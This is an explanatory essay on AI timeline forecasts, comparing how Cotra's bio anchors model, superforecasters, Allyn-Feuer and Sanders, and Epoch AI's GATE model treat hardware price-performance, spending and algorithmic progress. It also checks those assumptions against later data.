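effective computing = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic gain

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how each factor in Cotra's forecast (FLOP per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency) grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years and to level off by 2100 after increasing about a millionfold, which would take 50 years at a steady rate. Spending on the largest training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to 1 percent of the output of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, up to a total reduction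 from 2020 levels of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

Cotra's model relies on decades of compounding, but not much on transistors. She identified specific sources for a 144-fold gain over about 20 years. Better transistors supply a factor of three, designing chips for AI a factor of six, and lower costs the remaining factor of eight. The blogger nostalgebraist nevertheless objected that the whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If chips change less from year to year, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more sales, buyers can keep each chip longer, and mass production becomes cheaper. These savings would partly offset a slowdown, though each can be made only once.

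Cotra considered the hardware forecast one of the weakest parts of the report, especially after 2040. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less for them, and programmers used them more efficiently. At a 2.5-year doubling time, that correction equals about eight years of progress. Her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, although hardware was not the only reason.

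### What a slower rate changed

In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) forecast several of the quantities in Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put these forecasts into the model and left the rest of it unchanged.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
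|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that spending | About 2 years at first | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computing is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance that it is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
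| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The median moved 40 years later, mainly because of lower spending rather than slower hardware progress. By 2050, Cotra's inputs give about seven times as many FLOP per dollar as the superforecasters' inputs, but they allow more than a thousand times as much spending on a training run (about $500 billion, compared with $300 million). The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar also identify spending as the largest cause of the delay.

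The superforecasters would probably not have accepted the new date either. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at under 4 percent, but the model gives about 35 percent with their inputs. They presumably doubted that affordable computing would be enough.

### Under 1 percent by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a demanding standard, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They estimated the probabilities of ten necessary steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied them to get a 0.4 percent chance of meeting that standard.

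They gave the step about cost, where chips matter most, a 16 percent chance. They estimated that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, matching the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall by four or five orders of magnitude. From the improvement between the A100 and the H100, they calculated that FLOP per dollar was growing by 27 percent a year, doubling every 2.9 years. At that rate it would grow 38-fold in 15 years, with five years left to build the factories. They thought a tenfold gain almost certain and put the chance of a hundredfold gain at 48 percent.

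The rest would have to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were unsure how much AI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude, 10 percent for each. Every extra order of magnitude of hardware progress therefore adds about ten percentage points to the chance of meeting the cost target. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's Law for 15 years, the gain would be about 180-fold instead of 38-fold. That would raise the chance of meeting the cost target from 16 to about 23 percent, and the final estimate from 0.4 to about 0.6 percent. Even if meeting the target were certain, the final estimate would be 2.5 percent.

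The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more to these forecasts than the rate of chip progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it about five orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate, a difference equal to 33 years of progress at a two-year doubling time and 48 years at the slower rate they assume. Three of the five orders come from a study that needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one neuron, and two come from counting the moments when a neuron does not fire. The first adjustment is doubtful, because imitating a device in detail can take far more computing than the device itself does. For example, simulating a transistor takes many operations, although the transistor only switches on and off.

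### GATE and its ceiling

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI could automate the economy. In it, a dollar of hardware starts by buying 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, roughly what an H100 provides, and can never buy more than 10²³. The upper figure comes from an estimate of the most efficient possible silicon, with electricity at a tenth of today's price. The growth rate of hardware efficiency H falls as H approaches its maximum:

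growth rate = g × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

H₀ is the starting value, and the growth rate g begins at 0.275 a year, a doubling time of 2.5 years. If g halves every 29 years, H follows a Gompertz curve. FLOP per dollar then rises about 180-fold in 25 years, 3,000-fold in 50 and 35,000-fold in 100. A thousandfold gain takes 38 years, compared with 25 at a steady 2.5-year doubling time.

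g stays constant only if research spending keeps rising. Each doubling of H lowers g by about 5 percent, while each doubling of research spending raises it by about 10 percent. If spending stays flat, the thousandfold gain takes about 53 years.

The maximum may also be too high, because it is for 4-bit numbers and the starting value is for 16-bit ones. Using Epoch AI's 16-bit figure for the most efficient silicon lowers the maximum to about 10²², which reduces the largest possible gain from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold. With g constant, a thousandfold gain then takes 46 years. Epoch AI allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction, and a maximum of 10²¹, which is within that range, would limit the gain to a thousandfold.

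### Algorithms as a substitute for hardware

Better algorithms don't increase computing power, but they reduce the amount that a task needs. If hardware doubles every d years and algorithms halve the computing needed every a years, effective computing doubles every

1 / (1/d + 1/a) years

Cotra's values for *a* average about 2.5 years. In *GATE*, *a* starts at about one year. More recent evidence suggests even faster progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of running language models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a threefold improvement a year,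 which means the computing needed halved about every seven and a half months.

The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective computing takes.

| Hardware doubling time | Hardware alone | Algorithms halve needs every 2.5 years | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Threefold a year, up to a total of 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 11 years | 4.8 years | 7 years |
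| 5 years | 50 years | 17 years | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 10 years | 100 years | 20 years | 5.9 years | 33 years |

The rate of hardware progress would hardly matter if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but it would matter once they reached a limit. If algorithms can improve only 100-fold, a 1,000-fold gain needs another factor of ten from hardware, which takes 33 years if hardware takes ten years to improve twofold.

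Nobody knows where that limit is. Epoch AI considers values from 50 to 100 million for *GATE* and calls the choice highly speculative. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, are a discouraging precedent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* says that compilers improved quickly at first but now take two to five decades to double the efficiency of their output.

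Algorithmic progress may also depend on hardware. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* may be wrong to treat an algorithmic improvement as equally valuable at every scale. If some methods save much more computing in large models than in small ones, slower growth in computing would also slow the gains from algorithms.

### How the hardware assumptions have fared

So far, most of these forecasts have been too pessimistic about price-performance. They assume doubling times of 2.5 to 4.1 years, while Epoch AI's spending data for 2023 to 2025 give 1.7 years. The gap is smaller over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Cotra's assumed 2.5 years lies between the two.

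The superforecasters did worst. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside their 90 percent range for 2024, and the largest training run had cost more than they forecast for 2024. Several had started from an outdated list of prices and predicted future costs higher than what buyers were already paying.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast that computing power per dollar would grow 27 percent a year, which implies a 1.6-fold gain in the two years to the end of 2025. The average dollar bought 2.6 times as much by then. Part of the gain came from the unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's GB300, and without it the gain could be as low as 1.7-fold. They were right that transistors would improve slowly and that chip design offered more room for improvement. Two years and one new generation of chips are too little evidence to judge a 15-year forecast.

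Forecasts of energy efficiency are harder to score because the result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In a LessWrong discussion in the early 2020s, one participant gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundred times. The A100, the leading chip at the time, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. The B200 does 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, so chips would have to triple their efficiency again by 2028 to reach a tenfold gain at that precision. But Rubin, using 4-bit arithmetic, does about 22 times as many operations per joule as the A100 does at 16 bits. The participant expected much of the gain to come from low-precision matrix units, so the tenfold forecast has arguably come true already.

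The most pessimistic scenario, from Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), soon proved wrong. It assumed that memory bandwidth would keep growing at its old, slow rate and that developers would refuse to let training take much longer. Under those conditions, the computing used to train a model could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025. The name alone proves little, but the computing used for the largest training runs was growing by about 3.6 times a year, enough to exceed the scenario's 2030 limit within a year. Constantin had listed several ways around the bottleneck, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, and developers used both.

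None of this tests the forecasts' ceilings, which are decades away. The forecasts also leave out most memory costs, which have fallen more slowly than processor costs.

### Errors about AI itself

Cotra's date now looks much too late, but hardware explains little of the error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on FLOP per dollar and spending, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

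Cotra spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements. When the AI researcher John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, its forecast date for human-level AI moved to about 2030.

AI has advanced quickly since then. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But AI still fell short of doing nearly all valuable work. The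 same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with a best score of 2.5 percent in October 2025. Chips did not improve nearly fast enough in that year to explain the rise.

This progress also weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case, though nobody can score their forecast before 2043. A model that used a trillion parameters for each token and wrote 50 tokens a second would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a millionth of their lower estimate for the brain. The low end of the range has proved right for the work models can already do, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given only a 10 percent chance that AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less. Models may need far more computing for work they can't yet do.

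### Whether a slowdown would matter

One view is that a slowdown would only cause a delay. If a purpose needs a fixed amount of computing below the ceiling, steady doublings eventually supply it. People can also respond to slow hardware by spending more, improving algorithms, or looking for another approach to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued similarly against Cotra's date. He thought that if the current approach would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

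The other view is that timing and cost determine what happens in the meantime. If human-level AI costs $250,000 an hour to run, the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, a government might use it for a few vital problems, but the AI would not replace ordinary workers. Reaching $25 an hour through hardware alone would take 27 years if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, 66 years if it doubled every five, and 133 years if it doubled every ten.

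A longer wait also gives other events more time to intervene. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a severe depression happens about once in 200 years. A thousandfold gain takes 20 years at a two-year doubling time and 100 years at a ten-year doubling time. On their assumption, the chance of at least one severe depression is about 10 percent over 20 years and 39 percent over 100. A depression might only delay progress, but wars and regulation could change who builds the machines and for what purpose. A delay could also help by giving people more time to make the machines safe.

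Recent evidence suggests that limits on computing would slow AI without stopping it. Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores improved when the cost of running the test stayed the same. With that restriction, scores on a set of difficult science questions improved about half as fast. The restriction made much less difference on tests of mathematics and programming. However, a fixed budget still buys more computing as chips get cheaper, so a complete halt in hardware progress would slow AI further. Although a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, Gundlach and colleagues found the cost of running the best models was rising by between three and 18 times a year. Developers have so far used cheaper computing mainly to build more capable systems, and a slowdown would delay those systems most.
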